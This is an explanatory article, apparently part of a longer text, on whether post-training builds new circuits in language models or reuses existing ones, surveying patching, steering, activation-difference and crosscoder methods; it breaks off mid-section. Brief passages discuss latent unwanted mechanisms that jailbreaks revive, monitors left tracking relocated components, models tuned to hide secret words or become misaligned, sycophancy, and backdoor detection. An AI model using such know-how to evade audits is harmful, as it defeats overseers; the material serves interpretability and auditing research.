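# Whether post-training installs specific behavioural circuits in language models

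## What would it mean for post-training to install a circuit?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Developers train it in two phases. During pretraining, they adjust the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, until it predicts a huge body of ordinary text well. The result is the base model. Post-training is all later training, in which developers tune the model on example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards for correct answers. A base model may follow a question with more questions, while a post-trained model answers it and refuses some requests.

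Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, want to know how post-training changes a model's behaviour. It might build a mechanism that pretraining had not produced, or it might only strengthen an existing mechanism, activate it in new situations, or prevent it from activating. These changes can all look the same in the model's behaviour, so telling them apart requires some knowledge of the model's parts and of ways to intervene on them.

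### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 medium, a small, older OpenAI model still used in interpretability work, it has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. All layers read from it and add to it, and whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then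 converts the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For example, a head at the last word of a sentence can copy a name from the beginning into the residual stream at that position, where the model predicts the next word. Elhage and colleagues distinguish which tokens a head reads from and what information it copies from them. Post-training could change one without changing the other.

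The rest of each layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which handles every token separately. With minor terms left out, its output is

$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at one token, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are two vectors of weights that belong to neuron $i$, and $f$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron is therefore a trigger times an output vector. The trigger, $f(x\cdot k_i)$, is a single number that grows as the residual stream lines up with $k_i$. The output vector $v_i$ is the same whatever the text, and the trigger sets how much of it enters the stream.

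In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model and had graduate students read the 25 training passages that activated each one most. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. For example, one in layer 13 responded to text ending in a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". The neurons' output vectors were harder to interpret, and only those in the upper layers were much related to the next word. In at least 68% of cases, a layer's overall prediction matched none of its active neurons' individual predictions, so we should not expect one neuron per behaviour.

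Researchers therefore often work with directions instead. A direction is a vector in the space of a model's activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) that represents a concept or controls a behaviour, and it can involve many neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field's methods, explains that networks represent more features than they have neurons by assigning them nearly perpendicular directions. It also warns that finding a concept in the activations does not establish that the model uses it.

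### From the base model to the tuned one

The usual first stage of post-training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers. Next comes tuning on preferences. In the older recipe, people choose between pairs of the model's answers, developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices, and reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. A penalty keeps it close to where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

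$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where

$$h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\mathcal{D}$ the dataset of such triples, which $\mathbb{E}$ averages over. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training starts, so $h(y)$ measures how much higher or lower an answer's log-probability is under the model in training than under the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective keeps the model close to the reference.

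At the first step the two models are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if training then doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.63. Each update raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, and Rafailov and colleagues show that the update is largest for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

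The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities the model assigns to whole answers. Two sets of weights that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their internal computations differ, so the training objective does not determine whether DPO reuses existing circuits or builds new ones. The same is true of SFT and of reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer.

Developers have added stages to post-training over time. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (2025) traces the development from fine-tuning in 2018, through the reinforcement learning from human feedback used for ChatGPT in 2022, to DPO in 2023 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, whose developers relied on reinforcement learning. A model may now go through several of these stages. Tulu-3, an open model that many of the studies use because its makers published the intermediate versions, started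 as a Llama base model and went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. "Before training" can therefore refer to the base model or to the starting checkpoint, meaning the saved model from which a given stage begins. The starting checkpoint for DPO is usually an SFT model, and if a circuit is present there but missing from the base model, DPO did not create it.

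### Circuits and how to intervene on them

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that together cause a particular behaviour. The best-known example comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use this to direct attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name.

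Wang and colleagues also proposed tests for any such claim. A circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model, include everything the model uses for it, and contain no unnecessary parts. Their own circuit failed the hardest versions of these tests, which is a reason for caution about claims that a circuit is present in one model and missing from another.

In ablation, the crudest intervention, the researcher switches a component off and sees what stops working. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set a component's output to zero, perhaps because later components depend on its usual value, so they replaced the output with its average over similar sentences. Even then, ablation can make a component look less important than it is. When they ablated the name movers, backup heads that normally play no part in the copying took it over.

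Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give an example with two landmarks. Researchers save the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation replaced by the saved one. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the component carries information about which landmark the sentence concerns. The advantage over ablation is that patching holds constant everything the two prompts share, such as the language and the grammar.

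Patching an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into one that does not tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching the other way tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The two tests can disagree. If a behaviour needs two components at once, restoring only one does not bring it back, but breaking either one destroys it. If either component is enough on its own, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) also proves, for an idealised network with simple linear connections, that patching one site at a time cannot detect 30% of the dimensions of a certain class of interactions between two sites, and 71.4% when there are five sites. The saved activation can also come from a different checkpoint run on the same prompt. This cross-model patching is a main tool for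 comparing a model with its tuned version.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activations, or subtracts one, to find out what it controls. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a direction in GPT-2 medium that separates toxic from harmless comments. Subtracting it in the last layer while the model generated text cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.453 to 0.245 and slightly reduced fluency. When they subtracted a single neuron's output vector instead, the model completed the prompt "Holy" with "Cow!" rather than an obscenity. Steering proves that a direction can control a behaviour, but not that the model relies on that direction when nobody is steering.

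### One behaviour, three histories

A made-up example shows why these interventions are necessary. Suppose a model agrees with a user's wrong answer whenever a certain signal in its residual stream exceeds 1, and one neuron adds 1 to that signal per unit of activation. On the test prompt, the neuron's activation is 0.5, so the signal is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the model doesn't agree. After post-training, the signal is 1.2 and the model agrees. Training could have caused this increase by raising the neuron's output per unit of activation to 2.4, raising its activation to 1.2, or adding a new component that contributes 0.7.

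| What training did | Signal in the tuned model | Signal after ablating the old neuron | Starting checkpoint with the tuned trigger value | Starting checkpoint with the tuned output vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the output | 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Raised the trigger | 1.2 × 1 = 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Added a component | 0.5 × 1 + 0.7 = 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A researcher can tell the rows apart using the transplants in the last two columns, but not from the model's answers alone. Pasting the tuned trigger value into the starting checkpoint produces the behaviour only if training raised the trigger, and copying the output vector does so only if training raised the output. In the remaining case neither transplant works, and the researcher has to look for another component.

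Researchers running an ablation need to record the size of the signal as well as whether the behaviour survives. With the old neuron off, the signal is 0 in two rows and 0.7 in the third. All three values are below 1, so in every row the model stops giving in. A researcher who recorded only whether the behaviour survived would attribute it entirely to the old neuron in all three rows.

Eliciting the behaviour from the starting checkpoint also does not show that training used the existing mechanism. Forcing the old neuron's trigger up to 1.2 in that checkpoint makes the model give in whichever row is true, because all three histories begin from the same model. The experiment shows only that a usable mechanism existed before training.

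Finding that post-training raised a neuron's trigger doesn't fully explain the change, because the trigger depends on both the neuron's own weights $k_i$ and the residual stream $x$ that reaches it. If earlier layers now write something different into the stream, the neuron itself may be unchanged, and we then have to work out what is old and what is new in those earlier layers.

### The rival accounts

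Real models allow more possibilities than the toy, and five accounts cover most of what researchers propose. The simplest is strengthening, in which the circuit already works on the relevant prompts and training makes its effect stronger. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) gives an example. It identifies 189 attention heads that the base version of Qwen3-4B uses to pick up a labelling rule from examples in the prompt. The same heads, without a new search, also do this in the instruction-tuned version, and removing them does as much damage as removing every head in the model. The effect is about 2.5 times as strong after tuning. However, the example doesn't fit strengthening perfectly, because in the tuned model these heads account for only 79% of the part of the effect that follows the examples, compared with all of it in the base model.

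On the changed-trigger account, the starting checkpoint already contains the intact circuit, but it is inactive on the prompts in question, and training changes when it activates. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) report suggestive evidence from reasoning in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. They made the base model Olmo-3-7B begin its answers with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay" (two tokens in all). Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with reinforcement learning. For the reason just described, this result alone would not show that reinforcement learning works by the same route. But they also found that reinforcement learning makes such openings much more probable, and that the trained and base models differ most in their first two tokens and little afterwards. These findings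 suggest that reinforcement learning does use this route, although they describe the models' text and not their circuits.

Strengthening and a changed trigger are both forms of reuse, because the tuned behaviour depends on a mechanism that the starting checkpoint already had. In bypass, training removes a behaviour by teaching the model to keep the mechanism behind it from activating, while the mechanism itself stays in place. Lee and colleagues explain the drop in toxicity after DPO this way.

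Relocation means that a function survives but different components perform it. According to *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), circuits made of attention heads often migrate during tuning, while the MLP parts associated with stored knowledge largely stay where they are. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines ordinary models, which write from left to right, after they were converted into diffusion models, which fill in masked words. The inherited circuits survived where they suited the new task, but work that needed the whole text at once shifted to earlier layers.

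The remaining case is installation, where the tuned model depends on a computation that does not show up in fair tests of the starting checkpoint. Post-training normally leaves the number of heads and neurons unchanged, so a new circuit consists of existing parts performing a new computation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) argues for installation, reporting that SFT on reasoning examples steadily increases the number of attention heads that take part in reasoning.

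| Account | In the starting checkpoint | In the tuned model | In a transfer between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening | The circuit acts on the same prompts, but weakly | The same components have a larger effect | Amplifying the circuit in the starting checkpoint reproduces the behaviour |
| Changed trigger | The circuit works when something else sets it off | The same components now act on new prompts | Tuned activations from upstream switch on the old circuit |
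| Bypass | The circuit is active and causes the unwanted behaviour | The circuit is intact but quiet, and forcing it on revives the behaviour | Upstream activations from the starting checkpoint revive the behaviour |
| Relocation | One set of components does the work | Another set does it, and ablating the old set matters little | Patches at the old location fail, and patches at the new one carry the function |
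| Installation | No fair prompt, patch or steering finds the computation | Ablating the new circuit removes the behaviour | The new circuit's output brings the behaviour into the starting checkpoint |

Most experiments don't test these predictions cleanly. A component moved from one model into another still takes its inputs from the model around it. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) copied base-model weights for certain heads into tuned models and saw little change in behaviour. They could conclude that those weights did not account for the difference between the models, but not that every part of the mechanism was the same. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a circuit is always relative to a chosen behaviour, a way of measuring it, and a pair of contrasting prompts, so two searches may find different circuits in the same unchanged model.

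Reuse is also easier to establish than installation, because one good demonstration that a circuit from before post-training produces the behaviour is enough. The case for installation rests partly on not finding such a circuit, and the strength of that evidence depends on how thorough the search was. The accounts are compatible, since one stage of training may activate a circuit and the next may strengthen it.

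### A model in which installation cannot happen

Some theorists take reuse as their starting point. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, write a language model as $M=(\phi,g,\mathcal{S})$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a set of circuits, each of which turns a query into a response. The map $\phi$ turns a query $q$ into an internal representation, and $g$ turns the representation into a choice of circuit, possibly a random one. The model's answer is

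$$M(q)=(g\circ\phi)(q)(q)$$

The model selects a circuit for the query, then runs it on the query. Pretraining produces $M_0=(\phi_0,g_0,\mathcal{S}_0)$. Post-training may return only a model of the form $(\phi,g,\mathcal{S}_0)$, which has different routing but the same circuits as the pretrained model.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a stylised assumption. To support it, they cite findings that models learn from example reasoning even when the reasoning is wrong, that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well, and that base models already show reasoning behaviours. These findings all concern behaviour, and the toy example showed that such evidence is inconclusive. They use the assumption to prove a theorem about preference data. For any pretrained model and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons, there is some goal on which the tuned model falls short of the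 best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of circuits. The theorem holds within their stylised model, but it is not evidence that real post-training leaves $\mathcal{S}_0$ unchanged.

The formalism also treats each circuit in $\mathcal{S}_0$ as a fixed function, so post-training can select a circuit more often but cannot make it stronger. A more serious problem is that it separates routing from circuits, while in a real transformer the same heads and neurons compute both. Suppose training teaches a model a new rule for when to double-check its work, but the model could already double-check. Whether this counts as reuse or installation depends on whether the question is about the checking or the rule. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make this distinction in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They steered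 base models into reasoning steps and used the tuned model to determine when to apply them. The combination recovered about 76% of the performance gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only 11% for models trained by SFT on another model's reasoning. These results suggest that a single routing model is too simple to describe all of post-training.

### What hangs on the answer

Bypass is the worrying case for an auditor who wants to know what a tuned model might do. The model passes behavioural tests, but the unwanted mechanism is still there, and the right prompt or a little further training can reactivate it. Lee and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why people can so often jailbreak aligned models (talk them out of their safety training). Relocation creates a different problem, because a monitor that tracks the components found in the starting checkpoint may be tracking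 the wrong ones after tuning.

The answer also affects how developers should correct an unwanted behaviour. If a particular set of preference labels installed it, cleaning those labels should prevent it. Cleaning the labels would not fix a behaviour that comes from pretraining and that almost any chat training would switch on, which is how Gupta and colleagues explain why models give in to a user's suggested answer. In that case, developers would do better to target the circuit itself.

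## How are activation differences between a base and a tuned model measured?

In the toy example, a researcher could read one signal in both models. A real residual stream holds thousands of numbers at every token, and nobody knows in advance which of them matter. The usual first step is to run both models on the same text and subtract. For a text $x$, a layer $\ell$ and a token position $j$, the difference is

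$$\delta_{\ell,j}(x)=h^{\text{tuned}}_{\ell,j}(x)-h^{\text{start}}_{\ell,j}(x)$$

where $h$ is the residual stream after that layer and "start" is the starting checkpoint. Averaging over many texts gives the mean difference $\bar\delta_{\ell,j}$. The subtraction makes sense because the tuned model grew out of the other model's weights, so a direction usually keeps its role. Two models trained separately from scratch would use unrelated coordinates.

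The base and tuned models have to process identical tokens. If each generated its own answer, the activations would differ partly because the texts differ. Even with identical tokens, part of the difference on a chat-formatted prompt can come from the format itself, because the tuned model was trained on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and the base model may not have been.

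Averaging can also hide changes that depend on the kind of prompt. Suppose tuning moves the activations by +0.5 along some direction on harmful requests and by −0.5 on harmless ones. Over an equal mix of the two, the mean difference is 0. The average shows only what tuning does to all the texts alike, so a researcher who suspects a conditional change has to average each kind of prompt separately. *The Illusion of Expertise* (2026), which studies models that take in both images and text, uses this property to isolate the constant part of the difference. It runs both models on blank, shuffled and pure-noise images, which leave little else in the difference.

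### Directions within one model

A second measurement sounds similar but answers another question. Here the researcher takes two kinds of prompt, say harmful requests (A) and harmless ones (B), and subtracts their average activations within a single model $M$:

$$d^{M}=\bar h^{M}_{A}-\bar h^{M}_{B}$$

Researchers can take the difference between a model's mean activations on two kinds of input, which gives a direction that separates the two kinds. They do this in both the base and the tuned model, then compare the two directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

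A line of algebra connects the two measurements:

$$d^{\text{tuned}}-d^{\text{start}}=\bar\delta_A-\bar\delta_B$$

If tuning shifts the activations for every prompt by the same amount, the shift cancels on the right-hand side, so the activations can move a long way while the direction that separates A from B stays the same. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so it would still be 1 if tuning doubled the gap between harmful and harmless prompts without changing its direction.

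*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) compares four checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-32B, from the base model to the final one, by running each on the same transcripts. The directions for valence (roughly, how good or bad an internal state is) have cosine similarities close to 1 across the checkpoints, but the models' tendency to choose in line with valence grows markedly during DPO. The paper infers that DPO uses a representation that already existed. This is a reasonable inference about the representation, but the cosine similarities would be the same whether DPO strengthened an existing route from valence to choice or built a new one.

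### When is a difference large?

Cosine similarity can also make a real change look negligible. Suppose that at some token the base model's activation is (2, 1, 0) and the tuned model's is (2.2, 1.1, 0.5). The cosine is

$$\frac{2\times2.2+1\times1.1+0\times0.5}{\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{6.3}}\approx 0.98$$

which suggests that almost nothing happened. But 10% growth of the base activation would give (2.2, 1.1, 0), and subtracting that from the tuned activation leaves (0, 0, 0.5). Tuning lengthened the old activation and added a component that the base model did not have at all. A neuron whose trigger vector is (0, 0, 1) would go from an input of 0 to an input of 0.5.

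The cosine barely changes because it depends on the square of the new component's relative length. If the new component is perpendicular to the old activation and $r$ times as long, the cosine is $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$, or about $1-r^2/2$. Here $r$ is about 0.2, so the cosine drops by only about 0.02. The uniform growth matters less than it seems, since transformer layers rescale their input before using it.

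The length of the difference, about 0.55 in this example, is also hard to interpret on its own. Activations in the residual stream tend to get longer from layer to layer, so 0.55 might be a large change in an early layer and a trivial one near the end. Researchers therefore divide the difference by the typical length of an activation at the same layer. In the example, the base activation has length 2.24, so the difference is about 24% of it. *The Illusion of Expertise* uses a normalised difference of this kind to choose where in the network to intervene, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares normalised refusal directions layer by layer across training methods.

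Even a 24% difference might be ordinary variation between training runs. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, tested this by repeating the same training with different random seeds. They tuned Qwen3-1.7B on function calling, recorded which learned features in layers 14 and 22 were active together on 500 passages of general text, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs from each model. The SFT models differed from the base model in about 6% of pairs and from one another in 3.4% to 3.8%, so the difference between runs was more than half as large as the difference from the base model. After the same number of steps, DPO models differed from the base model in 3.2% to 3.6% of pairs, barely more than the 3.0% to 3.3% by which they differed from one another. After light reinforcement learning, the difference from the base model was entirely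 within the variation between runs.

Yet reinforcement learning raised accuracy on function calling, while the SFT gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and colleagues conclude little from this contrast because they measured accuracy on the task but displacement on general text. It is still a reason not to treat the size of an internal change as a measure of the size of a behavioural change.

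### The traces of narrow fine-tuning

Same-input differences are easiest to read after narrow fine-tuning, where all the training examples share one topic or habit. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 such models, built on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice, six had learned a game in which they hide a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

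They ran each model and its starting checkpoint on 10,000 passages of text unrelated to the fine-tuning, and averaged the middle-layer differences at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted these averages with a method called Patchscope. They wrote a prompt that repeats words, replaced the activation at its last token with a scaled copy of the difference, and recorded which words the model then predicted. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the fine-tuning topic, depending on the model and the type of training. Steering with the difference also brought out the topic. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered answer offered "a cozy cat coffee".

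Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to identify the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. With five test prompts, it identified the broad purpose correctly for 91% of the models. An agent without the readings did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

They attribute this to overfitting. When every training example shares a theme, a model can lower its loss by encoding the theme all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced only the tuned activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the starting checkpoint's value. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models they tried, so the models were using the shift. On ordinary text, the loss fell in two of the three, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, the loss rose slightly, but about as much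 as it did when they made the same replacement along control directions.

If overfitting causes the traces, more varied training data should weaken them. Minder and colleagues tested this by mixing ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning documents for the false-fact models. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic. However, mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B, so some of the improvement may come from weaker learning rather than less overfitting.

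Ordinary post-training covers thousands of topics, so a model has no single theme to encode constantly. Minder and colleagues found minimal traces or none after broad chat tuning. Narrowly tuned models are therefore poor stand-ins for the models developers release, and a method that works on narrow models may find nothing in a normal chat model. The lack of a readable trace means only that chat tuning caused no strong, constant shift on unrelated text, and chat tuning could still have changed the model a great deal on relevant prompts.

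The training recipe affects the traces as well. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) that had been given harmless quirks by several methods. Training on synthetic documents left readable traces in the activations. Mixing chat data into example conversations lowered the quality of the models' chat and made their reasoning less natural. In their own set of models, which had demographic biases planted in their medical reasoning, those trained with DPO stayed closer to the starting model than those trained with SFT. Two models can therefore behave alike but differ in how easy their activations are to read.

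### Connections before and after reinforcement learning

Activations show what a model computes, but not how much later layers depend on it. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, therefore scored the connections between components. They used edge attribution patching, a cheap approximation to ablation. An edge runs from the output $O$ of one attention or MLP block to the input $H$ of a later one. Removing $O$ from $H$ would change the loss $\mathcal{L}$ by approximately

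$$\Delta\mathcal{L}\approx-\langle\nabla_{H}\mathcal{L},\,O\rangle$$

where the gradient $\nabla_H\mathcal{L}$ measures how the loss responds to small changes in $H$. One forward and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, whereas real ablation would need a separate run for each.

They applied this to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, on three sets of mathematics problems. Each pair consists of an SFT model and the same model after further training. Three pairs used online reinforcement learning (GRPO or PPO), in which the model learns from answers it has just written, and the fourth used DPO. Their measure of activation intensity is the average absolute edge score, so it reflects estimated influence on the loss as well as the size of activations. They measured diversity by the entropy of the scores, which is higher when the scores are more spread out, and by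 their kurtosis, which is high when a few extreme edges dominate.

The table gives results on the College Math problems for the longest stretch of each answer analysed. The remaining pair, the one with a distilled Qwen model, ran out of memory at this length, but its intensity and entropy rose on shorter stretches.

| Model | Further training | Intensity (× 10⁻⁴) | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
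| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 5.87 → 5.99 | 0.253 → 0.283 | 331 → 212 |
| Mistral | PPO | 3.87 → 4.47 | 0.268 → 0.343 | 254 → 222 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 3.71 → 3.53 | 0.111 → 0.105 | 915 → 748 |

Reinforcement learning mostly increased intensity and entropy and lowered kurtosis, while the changes after DPO were weaker or inconsistent. One exception was DeepSeek-Math, whose intensity fell at all three shorter lengths on these same problems. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two methods to sampling. They argue that online reinforcement learning activates "dormant" circuits by exposing a model to many routes to an answer, while DPO uses a comparatively fixed set of pairs.

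There is only one DPO pair, with its own model and training data, so we can't tell how much of the contrast is due to DPO. The comparison also doesn't use identical tokens, because each model is scored on the answer it wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by keeping only questions that both models answered correctly and at similar length, but the wording still differs, so some of the change in the scores may come from the text. Running both models on both answers would separate the effect of the text from the effect of tuning. An average over all edges also cannot identify a dormant circuit or show that one became active.

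### Predicting how OLMo 3's values change

Activation differences can also be useful before any tuning. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels tried to predict the effect of preference training from the data alone. They used OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose makers released every stage and its training data. The longer write-up, *Where do LLM values come from*, describes how they measured values. The model answered 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, and the researchers ranked the values by how often its answers favoured them. Safety-related values rose during SFT and fell again during DPO, and the final reinforcement learning changed little.

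To predict the DPO step, they ran the SFT checkpoint on both answers in each preference pair and subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the chosen one. They averaged this over the dataset and took the dot product with a direction for each value, derived from answers that express it:

$$s_v = v\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[h(x_i,y_{w,i})-h(x_i,y_{l,i})\big]$$

This formula compares two texts in one model and doesn't use a tuned model. A high $s_v$ predicts that DPO will raise value $v$ relative to the other values. The predicted and actual rankings of changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.741, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

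Sun and colleagues note that most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often. Many safety-related values favour refusals, so they move together, and the method is probably detecting that single tendency rather than 265 separate ones. The drop in refusals itself seems well supported. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, describes separate work by the interpretability company Goodfire, which also found that preference training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

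When extended to other models and datasets, the method usually predicted better than chance, but it failed for both of OLMo's SFT stages and for DPO on a dataset called HH-Harmless. SFT data contains no rejected answers, so the method uses the model's own answer instead, which may be a poor reference point when training starts from a base model or overwrites much of what the model does. In HH-Harmless, the chosen answers are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted a safer model, but the tuned model became less safe. The chosen answers were still far less safe than what the model would have written by itself.

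Another experiment shows that the effect of training depends on what the model already tends to do, which the formula leaves out. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reverses the sign of every $s_v$, so if the average difference alone determined the effect of training, the swapped pairs would have an equal and opposite effect. Instead, the swapped pairs, which favour refusal, changed the model's values more than the originals did. The write-up concludes that it is easier to make this SFT model safer than to undo its existing habits.

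### From a difference to a cause

A large difference can have no effect on the behaviour, because later layers may not use it. To a first approximation, a difference $\delta$ changes a behavioural score by $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the activation. In the worked example, $\delta$ is (0.2, 0.1, 0.5). If the behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, $g$ is (1, 0, 0) and the effect is 0.2. The new component of 0.5 is the largest but contributes nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) applies a similar idea to detecting backdoors, which are behaviours that a hidden trigger sets off. It estimates how a difference would alter the final residual stream and decodes the estimated change instead of the raw direction.

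Two activation differences can also look alike when only one affects the model's behaviour, so measurements before and after training may not show which one does. *The Value Axis* (2026) reports on models trained with DPO to select particular words. Before DPO, the "value axis", a direction that tracks whether the model is on course, ranked the preferred word highest in 24.1% of responses, which is about chance. Afterwards it did so in 35.9%. A second direction, the "boundary axis", also rose. Steering along the boundary axis increased how often the models selected the word from 37.7% to 44.1%, but steering along the value axis did not increase it.

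An intervention needs a control, since any large enough change to a model's activations will disturb the model. *The Illusion of Expertise* subtracts the measured difference from the tuned model's activations, then repeats the test with a random direction of the same size and with the average difference from other training topics. Minder and colleagues argue that random directions are too weak a control, because later layers may barely respond to them. They instead used differences between the model's own activations at randomly chosen tokens.

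Chen and colleagues followed their measurements with such a test. Corrupting the features distinctive of the SFT model changed its output 12 times as much, on average, as corrupting matched random features. This result does not by itself show that SFT built a new mechanism. If it had, those features should matter more in the SFT model than in the base model, relative to the features distinctive of the base model. At two of the three settings they mattered less, and the third failed a validity check. Chen and colleagues therefore claim that SFT changed the structure of the activations, but they do not claim that it changed the mechanism.

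Small differences can also matter. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the weight changes from preference tuning into a few dominant components and a weak remainder, then applied each part separately to the starting model (*Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*). The dominant part produced nearly all of the visible change in behaviour, but when they restricted training to that part, the model did not recover the full solution, especially on unfamiliar problems. DPO in particular can alter behaviour with very small changes to the weights.

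The activation difference sometimes causes the behaviour. For sycophancy, the direction from the base model to the SFT model can itself make a model accept a user's wrong answer. Even then, the vector might be activating an existing circuit or supplying the output of a new one. A mean difference can also combine many features into one vector, so researchers have turned to crosscoders, learned dictionaries that split the activations of both models into shared and model-specific features.

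## Can learned feature dictionaries find what only the tuned model has?

Crosscoders build on the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to approximate a model's activations as sums of a few directions. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open Google model, the residual stream holds 2,304 numbers at each token. A dictionary for it might contain 73,728 directions, or latents, with about 100 active at each token. Each latent resembles an MLP neuron in that an encoder computes how active it is and a decoder vector sets what it adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces the reconstruction error but also penalises activity, because if the dictionary could use every latent at once, training would do little to give each one a separate meaning. With the penalty, many latents track a recognisable concept, such as requests for harmful instructions.

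### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, trained one such dictionary on two models at once. They ran both models on the same text and gave both activations to a shared encoder, so each latent $j$ has a single activation:

$$f_j(x)=\text{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x)+e_j^{\text{tuned}}\cdot h^{\text{tuned}}(x)+b_j\big)$$

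Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{tuned}}$ are encoder vectors, $b_j$ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each model $M$ then has its own decoder vectors $d_j^M$, which reconstruct its activation:

$$\hat h^{M}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{M}+b^{M}$$

Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, whose weight is $\mu$:

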